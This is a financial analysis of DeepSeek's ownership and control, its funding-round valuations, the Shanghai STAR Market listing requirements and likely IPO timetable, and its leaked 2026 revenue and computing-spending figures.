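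The main evidence for who controls Cheng'en, the largest shareholder, is a statement DeepSeek made in August when it bought shares in Unitree's IPO. In the statement, quoted in JRJ's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026), DeepSeek said that Liang controlled both Cheng'en and Chengli, which together held 68.7129% of DeepSeek at the time. It also called him the actual controller, the term in Chinese securities rules for the person who in fact directs a company. Song Sihang 宋思杭 (2026), in *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？*, found the same figures in the verification report on Unitree's strategic investors. This is good evidence because a false statement in an IPO document could have caused trouble for both companies. But the statement doesn't name Cheng'en's general partner, so the chain of control is less clear than for the other two partnerships.

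If Liang controls all three, the calculation for November is:

- 25.6041% + 49.7020% + 17.2650% + 7.0364% = 99.6075%

The national AI fund holds the remaining 0.3925%. Without Cheng'en, Liang would direct 49.9% of the votes, just short of a majority, so his control depends on whether DeepSeek's statement about Cheng'en was correct and is still true.

Liang does not currently need the votes of Chengli and Chengyan, because his own shares and Cheng'en's come to 75.3%. Chinese company law normally requires two-thirds of the votes for the most important decisions, such as changing the articles of association or issuing new capital. Even if every outside investor could vote and opposed him, their combined 24.7% would be too little to block those decisions. For now, the holding partnerships mainly protect Liang against future dilution. They also let DeepSeek deal with one shareholder instead of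 31.

DeepSeek's legal representative, the person authorised to sign on a Chinese company's behalf, is Pei Tian, not Liang, according to *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026) on the financial site Eastmoney. The position carries no shareholder votes.

### Liang's economic share

Liang's share of DeepSeek's value is much smaller than his share of the votes. IT Home reported an estimate of 67.42% after the second round, without showing the calculation. His direct stake accounts for 25.6041 percentage points, which leaves about 41.8 to come from Cheng'en. He would need to own about 84.1% of Cheng'en to reach that figure:

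- 25.6041% + (84.1% × 49.7020%) = about 67.4%

The estimate therefore gives him nothing from Chengli or Chengyan, whose shares belong economically to their investors.

Feng Yuchen 冯雨晨 (2026) identified the other owners of Cheng'en in *梁文锋带飞同学*, an article for the investment site PEdaily. Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao, a holding vehicle for senior people at High-Flyer and DeepSeek, holds 49.80% of the partnership. Three of these people, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, together held about 9.5% of DeepSeek through this vehicle before the second round. All three were early members of High-Flyer and, like Liang, studied at Zhejiang University.

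Cheng'en owned 60.19% of DeepSeek at that point, so a 9.5% stake in the company corresponds to about 15.8% of the partnership. That is almost exactly the share of the partnership not attributed to Liang in the 67.42% estimate. Feng's article and the estimate agree, but they may rely on the same company records, so they are not necessarily independent. If Liang himself owns the other 50.20% of Cheng'en, he must also own about 68% of Chengxin Rouzhao.

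After the second round, DeepSeek's value was divided roughly as follows, by calculation:

- Liang: 67.4%
- Li, Zheng and Chen: 7.9%
- Second-round investors in Chengyan: 17.3%
- June investors in Chengli: 7.0%
- The national AI fund: 0.4%

Tencent is probably the largest outside owner. Its 10 billion yuan was about a third of the money in Chengli, which gives it 2.3% of DeepSeek. The second round added about 1.7%, for a total of 4.0%. CATL's total is about 2.8%.

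Articles on Liang's wealth often count only part of his holding or use an old valuation. In August JRJ valued his direct stake at 155 billion yuan, excluding his interest in Cheng'en. Tide News reported that the Hurun list of China's richest people, published on 27 October, put his total wealth at 280 billion. Before the second round, his stake of about 81.7% in DeepSeek was worth about 287 billion at the June price, so Hurun may have used that price. At the second-round price, his smaller stake of 67.4% would be worth about 408 billion.

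### How Liang's 20 billion yuan was registered

The register shows no new shares for Liang in the June round. His direct contribution was 5.1 million yuan after the April increase and was unchanged in July and November.

Unless Liang paid far more per share than the national AI fund did, his money did not go into Chengli, despite what Tide News' wording implies. The fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for 0.2793% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion. If Liang had invested through Chengli, he would have paid about 50 billion yuan for its 8.52% stake, which gives a valuation of about 587 billion.

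Liang's reported 20 billion yuan most likely paid for the April capital increase, which raised DeepSeek's registered capital by 5 million yuan, all in his name, and lifted his direct stake from 1% to 34%. If so, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, while the outside investors paid about 21,400 yuan in June. At their price, 20 billion yuan would have bought about 0.93 million yuan of registered capital, less than a fifth of what he received.

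The other owners of Cheng'en would have borne the cost of that discount. If their part of the partnership did not change, the April increase cut their share of DeepSeek from about 15.7% to 10.5%. They may have agreed because Liang was putting in so much of his own money, or because the parties had settled the price long before outsiders valued the company at 350 billion yuan.

The link between the April shares and the 20 billion is an inference, because the register records Liang's holding but not what he paid for it. He could have lent DeepSeek the money or contributed it without taking new shares. He may also have paid a small amount in April and made a separate contribution later.

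DoNews' article on the April increase put Liang's total holding at 84.3%, which appears to be out of date. With 84.1% of Cheng'en, he would have had 84.3% of DeepSeek before the increase and about 89.5% after it.

### Testing the reported valuations

The register lists the share of DeepSeek sold in each round, so the reported valuations can be checked. The June calculation should use only the money from outside investors, because none of the shares registered in July went to Liang. The outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.80% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 352 billion yuan. The national AI fund's investment implies almost the same valuation, 351 billion yuan.

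The press reported several different valuations for that round. The table shows how much of DeepSeek 31 billion yuan would have bought at each.

| Source | Reported June valuation (billion yuan) | Outside stake this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | About 330, post-money | 9.4% |
| Feng | 350, post-money | 8.9% |
| JRJ | Nearly 400 | 7.8% |
| Commentary in Sinocism | About 367.5, pre-money | 7.8% |
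| Register, by calculation | 352, post-money | 8.8% |

Feng's figure fits best. The figure in the commentary that Sinocism translated may have the same origin as JRJ's, because 367.5 billion yuan plus 31 billion of outside money equals 398.5 billion. For those two figures to be right, the outside investors must have paid about 35 billion yuan for their stake, 4 billion more than the reported total.

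In the second round, the new registered capital was 3.471211 million yuan out of 19.918707 million, or 17.43%. The calculation is:

- 105.5 billion ÷ 17.43% = about 605 billion yuan

The reported post-money valuation was 615.5 billion, about 10 billion higher. If the round had raised only 100 billion, the result would be 574 billion, even further from the reported figure.

Subtracting the new money from 605 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, the figure Caijing's sources gave in July. DeepSeek therefore seems to have doubled the size of the round without changing the price. The figure of 615.5 billion may be a one-digit error, since 500 plus 105.5 is 605.5, or it may include about 1.6% of extra shares set aside for employees, which would not yet be on the register. The difference is too small to matter much, but 605 billion is the better figure.

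DeepSeek's share price rose by about 42% between the two rounds. The shares that outside investors bought for 31 billion yuan in June were worth about 44 billion yuan at the second-round price. Both prices come from deals in which DeepSeek chose its investors and gave them little information, so they are weak evidence of what the public would pay.

### What the register does not show

The register lists the shareholders and their registered capital, but not the contracts between them. It therefore omits the information rights and priority in later rounds that JRJ reported. Investors in private companies often negotiate a right to sell their shares back if the company fails to list by a certain date. They may also ask for a veto over particular decisions or protection if a later round sets a lower price. DeepSeek's refusal to negotiate makes such generous terms less likely, but does not rule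 them out.

The partnership agreements could also allow the limited partners to replace Chengce under certain conditions, or require their consent before it sells the shares. DeepSeek's articles of association could divide votes differently from registered capital, which Chinese law allows for a limited liability company. The calculation of 99.6% assumes that votes are proportional to registered capital.

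A person can also hold shares on someone else's behalf under a private agreement, and the register would show only the named holder. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this at DeepSeek, but a sponsor would have to check before a listing.

DeepSeek's employees are also not listed as direct shareholders, and Feng described Chengxin Rouzhao only as a vehicle for core executives. The employees' options will appear in the register only once employees exercise them and receive shares. If DeepSeek issues new shares for this purpose, every existing owner's percentage will fall, whereas taking the shares from Cheng'en would reduce only the holdings of Liang and his three colleagues.

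## What Shanghai's listing rules require and how long the steps take

DeepSeek probably cannot apply for a STAR Market listing before March 2027. Chinese rules require about three months of pre-listing tutoring, counted from the date a securities firm registers the tutoring with the CSRC. By early December 2026, the press had not reported a registration. Waiting would help DeepSeek because, with accounts for the whole of 2026, it could probably use one of the STAR Market's ordinary entry standards as well as the one that the Shanghai exchange opened to AI companies in June.

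### Conversion into a joint-stock company

Only a joint-stock company, which divides its capital into equal shares, can sell shares to the public. DeepSeek was still a limited liability company in September, judging by the full Chinese name that the 21st Century Business Herald printed. If it converted, the company register would show its new name and company type.

The CSRC's 2023 registration measures require three years of operation, which a limited liability company can count from its founding if it converts its net assets into shares at book value. DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, so it reached three years in July 2026, the month of the first listing reports. If it revalued its assets for the conversion, the count would start again.

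DeepSeek will also need far more shares. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR listing rules require share capital of at least 30 million yuan after the IPO, and DeepSeek's registered capital is 19.9 million. A company must sell at least 25% of its shares to the public, or 10% if its share capital is above 400 million yuan. If DeepSeek sold new shares at the second-round valuation of about 605 billion yuan, a 25% stake would cost investors about 200 billion and a 10% stake about 67 billion, so it will almost certainly raise its share capital above 400 million. It can do this by turning part of what investors paid into share capital, which would leave every owner's percentage the same.

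### Tutoring and the acceptance check

After signing a tutoring agreement, the securities firm has five working days to register it with the CSRC's local office, which for DeepSeek is in Zhejiang province. The firm then teaches the directors, senior managers and main shareholders their legal duties and helps the company fix weaknesses in its accounts and internal controls. The CSRC publishes the registration and the firm's progress reports on its website. DeepSeek's registration would be the first official evidence of an IPO plan, and it would show whether CITIC Securities has the job.

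At the end, the local office checks whether the firm has done the tutoring properly. This acceptance check can take up to 20 working days, not counting time spent waiting for answers. The check does not cover whether the company qualifies for a listing, which the exchange decides.

### From application to first trading day

The company then sends the exchange its prospectus, audited accounts and the sponsor's recommendation. Under the STAR Market review rules, as amended in 2020, the exchange either rejects the application or sends it with a favourable opinion to the CSRC for registration. DeepSeek would also need exchange review and CSRC registration to list in Shenzhen, under that exchange's 2024 review rules.

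The exchange has five working days to decide whether an application is complete enough to accept. It then publishes the prospectus, and the public would see DeepSeek's accounts for the first time. The CSRC guidance *监管规则适用指引——发行类第10号* requires the prospectus to open with a statement to investors, signed by the actual controller or the chair, on the purpose of the listing, the need for the money and the plans for using it. Liang, who has given very few interviews, might therefore have to explain in public why DeepSeek wants to list.

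The exchange sends its first questions within 20 working days of accepting the application and often asks further rounds. It publishes both the questions and the answers. Its listing committee then meets and votes. The committee's notice of 13 April 2026 on Keboda, a listed company that wanted to raise more money, is typical. It gives the result, the main question from the meeting and whether anything remained to be settled. The committee had asked whether Keboda had calculated its funding gap correctly and was raising a reasonable amount. DeepSeek can expect a similar question, since it reportedly raised more than 150 billion yuan in its two private rounds.

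The CSRC has 20 working days to decide on registration. Its approval lasts a year, and the company chooses when to sell within that time. The sponsor then collects bids from professional investors, sets a price and allots the shares. Trading usually begins within a few weeks.

| Step | What becomes public | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | New company name and type | Company register |
| Tutoring | Registration, securities firm, progress reports | CSRC website |
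| Acceptance check | Completion of the tutoring | CSRC website |
| Application accepted | Prospectus and audited accounts | Exchange website |
| Questions | Each round, with the company's answers | Exchange website |
| Committee review | Meeting date, result and main questions | Exchange website |
| CSRC registration | Decision | CSRC and exchange websites |
| Sale of shares | Price, allotments and first trading day | Exchange website |

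Since 2025 the exchange has offered some technology companies a confidential review of their draft application if early disclosure could harm their business. If DeepSeek used this option, outsiders would learn of the review only after the company formally applied. The review could shorten the public stage, but DeepSeek would still have to complete the tutoring.

### The five entry standards

A company needs to meet only one of the STAR Market's five main standards. Each sets a minimum expected market value, which is the issue price multiplied by the number of shares after the IPO. DeepSeek's private valuation is about 150 times the highest minimum, so whether it meets a standard depends on that standard's other conditions.

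The table applies them to leaked figures that the Herald repeated. According to those figures, revenue was about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025.

| Standard | Minimum market value (yuan) | Other main conditions | On 2025 accounts | On 2026 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | Profits in both of the last two years, totalling 50 million; or a profit and 100 million in revenue last year | No | Unknown |
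| Second | 1.5 billion | 200 million in revenue last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years | No | Probably |
| Third | 2 billion | 300 million in revenue last year; 100 million in operating cash flow over three years | No | Unknown |
| Fourth | 3 billion | 300 million in revenue last year | No | Probably |
| Fifth | 4 billion | Advanced technology, results so far, a large market and any official approvals needed | Probably | Probably |

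If the leaked figures are right, DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was below every revenue threshold in the table, so an application based on the 2025 accounts would have had to use the fifth standard. With the 2026 accounts, the fourth would be simpler, because it has no profit requirement and its revenue test leaves the exchange less to judge. By July 2026 the STAR Market had admitted 63 unprofitable companies, 24 of them under the fifth standard, according to the China Securities Journal 中国证券报 (2026), so about 39 had entered by other routes.

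The company also has to show that it belongs on a board for science and technology. The exchange's draft filing rules of June 2026, which would replace a version from April 2024, contain four tests:

- research spending of at least 5% of revenue, or 80 million yuan in total, over three years
- research staff of at least 10% of employees
- at least seven invention patents in use in the main business
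- annual revenue growth averaging 25% over three years, or 300 million yuan in revenue last year

DeepSeek should pass the two research tests easily. Software companies do not need the patents if they spend at least 10% of revenue on research, and companies using the fifth standard are exempt from the revenue test. The draft also bars companies mainly engaged in finance or investment, so Liang could not merge High-Flyer's fund business into DeepSeek and list the two together if finance became the main business.

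### How the fifth standard came to cover AI

CSRC chair Wu Qing announced the extension on 17 June 2026 at the Lujiazui Forum, a financial conference in Shanghai. He said the regulator would actively support good large-model companies in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The CSRC had already named AI, commercial space and low-altitude flight as fields for the fifth standard in June 2025, according to drafting notes from the Shanghai Stock Exchange 上海证券交易所. But AI companies had no detailed conditions to follow until the exchange issued Guideline No. 10 at the time of Wu's speech.

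The guideline covers companies that develop large models themselves, offer models as a service or build applications on them. The main conditions are:

- **Technology.** The company must have a clear technical advantage, a major research result or a leading role in a national AI project. It has to support its case with evidence such as its rankings in major model evaluations over the past year.
- **Results.** At least one large-model product must already be on the market and in large-scale use. The evidence can include user numbers, recent model usage and download rankings in major AI communities.
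- **Approvals.** The company must have completed the official assessments and filings that its public services require.
- **Standing.** It must rank near the top of its industry and have recognition from the market.
- **Business.** It needs a large market and a definite plan for making money.
- **Compliance.** It must follow the rules on data, privacy, intellectual property and national security, and for any foreign business also those on technology exports.

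None of these conditions includes a number. The exchange's guideline for rocket companies is much easier to check because it requires a company to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology. "Large-scale use" of a model is open to wide interpretation, so an AI company depends more on the exchange's judgment. The Shanghai Stock Exchange explained in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) that a launch and large-scale use are strong evidence of a viable business model.

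The download rankings suit DeepSeek particularly well because people who run its free models on their own computers help it qualify, even though they may pay it nothing. A July commentary on DoNews called the standard practically tailor-made for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek fits the business condition less well. According to the same commentary, its managers told potential investors that the company would stay focused on frontier research rather than short-term commercial projects. This does not rule out the fifth standard, since the guideline requires a plan rather than a profit, and DeepSeek already sells access to its models. But the prospectus would have to describe the business in more detail than Liang has usually chosen to.

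The drafting notes also call investment by experienced professional institutions an important factor in judging a company's standing. DeepSeek had no such investors until its June round, which the company register recorded on 15 July, four weeks after Wu's speech. The DoNews commentator speculated that DeepSeek was raising the second round to bring in more state funds. State investors did supply about a quarter of that money, but DeepSeek also needed cash for computing, so their presence is weak evidence of its motive.

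### Control, shareholders and independence

For a STAR Market listing, the CSRC's registration measures require a company to have had the same actual controller for at least two years. If DeepSeek applied in March 2027, that period would begin in March 2025. DeepSeek should meet the requirement if Liang controlled Ningbo Cheng'en throughout. The April 2026 capital increase raised his direct stake but did not bring in a new controller.

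There must also have been no major adverse change among directors, senior managers and core technical staff in those two years. Under its 2019 guidance on STAR Market reviews, the exchange judges this by how many people have left and how much their departures have hurt the business. Of those who have left DeepSeek, JRJ described Luo Fuli as a core contributor to the V3 model and Guo Daya as a core researcher on R1. Neither departure would necessarily block a listing, but the exchange would probably ask about both. DeepSeek decides whom to name as core technical staff, subject to the sponsor's checks.

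The rules allow the holding partnerships in principle, but DeepSeek would have to disclose much more about them than the company register shows. CSRC guidance from 2021 requires that, before applying to list, a company end any arrangement in which one person secretly holds shares for another. The company must also explain who became a shareholder in the previous 12 months, why, and at what price. These new shareholders must keep their shares for 36 months from the date they received them. Hangzhou Chengyan entered the register on 17 November 2026, so it would have to keep its shares until November 2029.

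The sponsor would have to identify the investors behind partnerships that exist only to hold DeepSeek shares, partly because Chinese law treats a sale to more than 200 people as a public offering. A properly registered investment fund normally counts as one investor. Chengyan's 31 outside investors are therefore unlikely to be a problem by themselves, though the sponsor would need to know what kind of entity each is. The prospectus must also describe recent changes in capital, so it should show what Liang paid for his April shares.

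A listed company's assets, staff, finances and management must be independent of its controller's other businesses, which in DeepSeek's case include High-Flyer. Under the 2019 guidance, competition from such a business is normally a serious obstacle if its revenue or gross profit from the same activity is at least 30% of the listed company's. High-Flyer manages money and does not appear to sell AI models, so it probably does not compete with DeepSeek.

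DeepSeek used High-Flyer's computing clusters and borrowed some of its staff, and there is no public record of what it paid. Chinese rules allow a company to do business with its controller's other firms if the terms are fair and the company does not depend too heavily on those firms. DeepSeek would have to buy any High-Flyer computers it still uses or sign contracts to use them at market prices. CITIC would also need to examine the other companies Liang controls, and DoNews counted 16 companies in which he holds a position.

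### The earliest application and listing dates

On 10 September the Herald reported that it had found no tutoring registration for DeepSeek on the website of the CSRC's Zhejiang office. It wrote that DeepSeek would have to register that month to have a chance of applying in 2026. That was optimistic, because DeepSeek needed to register by about 3 September to finish three months of tutoring and leave the local office its full 20 working days for its check before 31 December. According to the Herald's source, DeepSeek had not yet signed a tutoring agreement as of 9 September. A registration in late September could have worked only if the office finished its check very quickly.

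The lack of news since then is weaker evidence than the CSRC's own records, but Chinese financial reporters watch those records closely and are unlikely to ignore DeepSeek. If DeepSeek registered unnoticed in September, it could still apply at the very end of 2026. Otherwise it cannot meet the reported target of applying in 2026 unless the CSRC makes an exception. The rule leaves some room for one because, according to China Newsweek, tutoring must last three months only "in principle".

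The timetable below assumes a registration on Monday 7 December 2026. The faster version allows one week for the acceptance check and no delay in DeepSeek's answers. The slower version uses the full time allowed at each stage. In both, the exchange and the CSRC use the full three months they share for review and registration. DeepSeek gets up to three more months to answer questions.

| Step | Faster | Slower |
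|---|---|---|
| Tutoring registered | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| Three months completed | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |
| Application | 15 March | 6 April |
| Application accepted | 22 March | 13 April |
| CSRC registration | 22 June | 13 October |
| First trading day | Mid-July | Early November |

The authorities can move faster than their time limits require, and they can also pause the count, for example when a company has to update its accounts. Each week's delay in registering pushes every later date back by about a week. A listing in 2027 is therefore realistic, but The Wall Street Journal's "early in 2027" is very hard to reconcile with a registration in December, because tutoring would end on 8 March, leaving just over three weeks of the first quarter for the whole review and the sale of shares. The Journal's date makes more sense for the application than for the listing.

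The timing of the accounts suggests a similar date. DeepSeek reportedly wants its financial statements ready by the end of December, but an auditor cannot sign off on a year before it is over, so they must cover a period ending earlier, perhaps in June or September. Under CSRC rules, accounts normally stay valid for six months after the period they cover. Accounts to the end of September would expire at the end of March 2027, soon after the earliest application date in the table, and DeepSeek would have to update them during the review.

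An investment banker told the Herald that DeepSeek might want its valuation based on a full year of accounts instead of an annualised figure from a few good months. Using the 2026 accounts would also make the fourth listing standard available. If they were ready in March or April, DeepSeek would lose little time by waiting for them.

### Why Shanghai and not Hong Kong

DeepSeek's rivals Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in 2026, and a third, Moonshot AI, has applied confidentially to list there, according to the technology outlet Bianews. Since 2018 the Hong Kong exchange has opened its market to companies with weighted voting rights, in which some shares carry more votes than others, and to early-stage specialist technology companies, according to Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing 香港交易所 (2026).

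None of the reports explains why DeepSeek prefers the mainland, but its shareholders are a likely reason. They include state funds, state telecom companies and many listed mainland businesses, and they invested in yuan through mainland partnerships. After a Shanghai listing and the required waiting period, their shares could trade in the same currency and under the same legal system. A mainland company listing in Hong Kong has to file with the CSRC, and existing owners' shares can't trade there until they are included in a CSRC filing.

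The timing of the policy also helps. When Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing to list, the exchange had not yet published its conditions for AI companies under the fifth standard. By the time DeepSeek had outside investors, Shanghai was openly inviting companies like it to list. The fifth standard route requires a market value of at least 4 billion yuan (US$591 million), according to Shen's South China Morning Post article, *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*.

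Weighted voting rights give DeepSeek little reason to choose Hong Kong over Shanghai. The STAR Market allows them too and had admitted ten companies with special share structures by July, the China Securities Journal reported. Liang also already controls nearly all of DeepSeek's votes without them.

Hong Kong would have offered a confidential application, no compulsory tutoring, easier access to foreign investors and money in a freely convertible currency. Raising money repeatedly is also easier there, because shareholders can authorise the board in advance to issue new shares worth up to 20% of the existing total. A company can then complete a sale in days. In Shanghai, a listed company usually needs another exchange review to raise more money, as Keboda did in April. This could be the largest drawback of listing at home for a company that keeps needing more chips and data centres.

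## Leaked business figures, spending plans and risks

In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek reportedly earned about 475 million yuan in revenue and spent about 11 billion yuan on computing. Both figures come from a leak that DeepSeek has not confirmed. They suggest that it makes a good margin on its sales, but that those sales are still tiny compared with its spending and valuation.

### Where the figures come from

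The Information published the figures on 26 August in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, citing two people with knowledge of the company's finances. Zhidx relayed them in more detail that afternoon in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The 2025 revenue in the table is calculated from the reported tenfold increase.

| | All of 2025 | January to July 2026 |
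|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About 47.5 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Gross margin | – | 44.6% |
| Gross margin on the API | – | 82.9% |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. The infrastructure figure covers both renting servers with AI chips and buying chips and other computing equipment.

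Other outlets repeated the figures for weeks, apparently without sources of their own. The Herald did so on 10 September, but it left out the net loss and noted that the numbers were not company accounts and would need checking against an audit or a prospectus. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, Zhang Yaqi 张雅琦 of Wallstreetcn attributed the loss figure to Bloomberg, which would mean a second newsroom had obtained it. But Zhidx attributed the loss figure, like the others, to The Information, so all the figures probably come from the same two people.

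Zhang also described the loss as narrowing, which is misleading because the comparison is between seven months of 2026 and all of 2025. DeepSeek's average monthly loss rose from 78 million yuan in 2025 to about 102 million in 2026, while its average monthly revenue grew about 17-fold.

### Margins, losses and computing costs

The gap between the two margins is odd because nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, as Zhang reported a month later in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. The most likely explanation is the chatbot, which is free and carries no advertising but still costs money to run. If the API brought in all 475 million yuan, its gross profit was about 394 million. DeepSeek's total gross profit was only about 212 million, so the chatbot would have cost roughly 182 million.

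Press accounts that compare the 82.9% with American companies' margins are therefore too favorable to DeepSeek. The overall margin of 44.6% is a better comparison, and it is somewhat above the 39% that The Information reported for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 but well below the 63% that Anthropic expected for the year.

DeepSeek's gross profit of 212 million yuan and net loss of 715 million imply about 927 million in other costs, ignoring tax and other income. Most of that is presumably research spending, but the published figures do not separate it from administration or marketing. They also omit DeepSeek's cash, its number of customers, the countries it sells to and its payments to High-Flyer. If High-Flyer provided computing below the market price, the loss understates the cost of running DeepSeek.

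The 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending is much larger than the loss. The Chinese technology outlet Ifeng Tech warned in *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) that revenue and infrastructure spending are different measures and cannot be combined to calculate the loss. A company that buys chips normally spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. DeepSeek's revenue and loss together imply total costs of about 1.2 billion yuan, so it had probably not yet recorded most of the 11 billion as an expense by the end of July.

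If DeepSeek spent 9 billion yuan on equipment and wrote it off over five years, its costs would rise by 1.8 billion yuan a year, more than its total costs from January to July. The effect on the 2026 accounts depends on how much of the money went on buying equipment and how much on renting servers, because companies usually record rent as an expense as they use the servers.

### The August price rise

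DeepSeek announced higher API prices on 6 August, which took effect on 17 August. It also began charging twice as much at peak times as at other times. Prices are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Cached input is text the system has recently processed and can reuse with little computation. The old prices here are calculated from the percentage increases that Zhidx published.

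| Yuan per million tokens | Old price | New off-peak price | New peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| V4-Flash, other input | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| V4-Flash, output | 2.00 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| V4-Pro, other input | 3.00 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6.00 | 13.50 | 27.00 |

Press reports put the increase at 2.3 to 4.5 times the old price, which matches the output prices. Input prices rose 1.5 to 12 times, so the effect on a customer's bill depends on how and when they use the model. Even at peak times, V4-Pro's output cost US$3.96 per million tokens, against US$15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and US$25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Zhang.

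Part of the increase did not last. Jiang Yu 江宇 of Zhidx reported in *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (2026) that DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September at prices about 60% below those of the previous Flash model. That would put its output price at about 3.6 yuan at peak times and 1.8 yuan otherwise, slightly less than Flash customers had paid before August.

The newest revenue figure dates from 24 September, when The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached US$1 billion, or about 6.7 billion yuan. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter said Liang gave the figure to potential investors at a confidential meeting. In mid-July The Information had put annualised revenue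 at US$400 million to US$500 million.

Liang also said at the meeting that DeepSeek had not lost any customers because of the price rise. That may be true even if each customer now buys less. Revenue rose to between 2 and 2.5 times its July level while output prices rose at least as much, so the new prices alone could account for most of the growth. It is also unclear whether the US$1 billion reflects the cheaper Flash model.

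The Herald had expected DeepSeek to treat raising revenue as urgent before a listing. Two weeks later, Liang reportedly told investors that raising revenue was not a priority. The price rise is consistent with that statement, since DeepSeek uses less than 30% of its computing power to serve customers and more than 70% to train new models. Higher prices, with a discount for off-peak use, can also ration scarce computing power.

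### The valuation compared with revenue

Investors often divide a company's valuation by its annual revenue. Annualising the leaked seven months gives:

- 475 million ÷ 7 × 12 = about 814 million yuan

The second funding round valued DeepSeek at about 605 billion yuan, based on a calculation from the company register, or about 743 times its annualised revenue. The reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan would be 756 times that revenue.

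The ratio falls quickly with more recent revenue. The rows with price increases assume that all prices rose by the stated amount and usage stayed the same.

| Revenue used | Annual revenue (billion yuan) | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 0.0475 | About 12,700 |
| January to July 2026, annualised | 0.81 | 743 |
| The same, with prices 2.3 times as high | 1.87 | 323 |
| The same, with prices 4.5 times as high | 3.66 | 165 |
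| Annualised revenue reported in July | 2.7–3.4 | 180–225 |
| The same, with prices 2.3 times as high | 6.2–7.7 | 78–98 |
| Annualised revenue reported in September | 6.7 | 90 |

The best current estimate is therefore about 90, not 743, but the September figure is somewhat doubtful. The July figure is hard to reconcile with the leaked total of 475 million yuan. US$400 million to US$500 million a year is 224 million to 280 million yuan a month, so two months at that rate would nearly match or even exceed that total. Either revenue jumped suddenly at the start of the summer or someone annualised an unusually good few weeks. The calculation may also have included customers' advance payments, which accounts would not count as revenue until the customers used them.

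A prospectus would show DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2026, which would be about 3 billion yuan if revenue stayed at the September rate until the end of December. DeepSeek's valuation would be about 200 times that. At the present valuation, the company would need revenue of 30 billion yuan a year, about 4.5 times the September rate, for the ratio to fall to 20. Some investors told Caijing that conventional cash-flow models no longer explained the price and that it was closer to a long-term bet on DeepSeek achieving artificial general intelligence, according to JRJ.

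### Computing power and the Ulanqab data centre

Zhitong Finance reported that DeepSeek wanted its new private funding mainly for computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff. The leaked figures make the need for computing plausible. Even the higher estimate of High-Flyer's 2025 revenue is less than half of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in seven months, so Liang could no longer have funded DeepSeek from the hedge fund's fees alone.

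The company is reportedly building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. According to JRJ, it advertised for a senior operations engineer and a senior delivery manager there in April, and added a post for a data-centre design planner in June. These advertisements are firmer evidence of the project than unnamed sources, but they do not give its size, cost or opening date.

DeepSeek also bought about 175 million yuan of shares in the IPO of ChangXin, a Chinese memory chip maker. Together with its Unitree shares, that comes to about 316 million yuan, or two-thirds of its revenue for January to July.

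The two funding rounds raised about 156.5 billion yuan, including a reported 20 billion from Liang. That would cover more than eight years of infrastructure spending at the early 2026 rate of about 19 billion yuan a year. DeepSeek must therefore either expect to spend far more or have raised much more than it needs. An industry analyst quoted by the Shanghai Securities News thought DeepSeek was already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to reach between 5 and 8 trillion in 2027. Spending on computing could then rise several times, according to Global Times. If DeepSeek's spending rose fivefold, the money would last about 20 months. DeepSeek did not comment on the fundraising plans.

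So the company probably does not need money from an IPO in 2027 to keep going, but it might by 2028.

### Hiring, departures and share options

DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September, when it advertised about 150 engineering jobs. In June it had said it was trying to at least double the size of every department, and had advertised 33 kinds of job in areas from algorithms to administration. But the September jobs were all for engineers who write server-side software or develop the flexible computing systems that AI agents run on, and none was in AI research. Most called for two to ten years' experience.

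Cui Tianyi, who leads DeepSeek's Harness team, said that data, training jobs, agents and users were all increasing sharply, and that computer systems become much more complex as they grow. Hiring these engineers should help DeepSeek serve more customers, but it does not replace the researchers the company has lost.

JRJ reported that Luo Fuli's new salary at Xiaomi was around 10 million yuan a year and that Guo Daya's total package at ByteDance was close to 100 million yuan. It gave no source for either figure. Guo's package would equal about a fifth of DeepSeek's revenue from January to July.

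DeepSeek gave its employees share options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. An option is worth having only if the shares are worth more than that price. Before the June round, an employee comparing options with a cash offer from ByteDance had little information about what DeepSeek's shares were worth. Rivals' successful listings made the problem worse, because people at those companies could look up the value of their shares.

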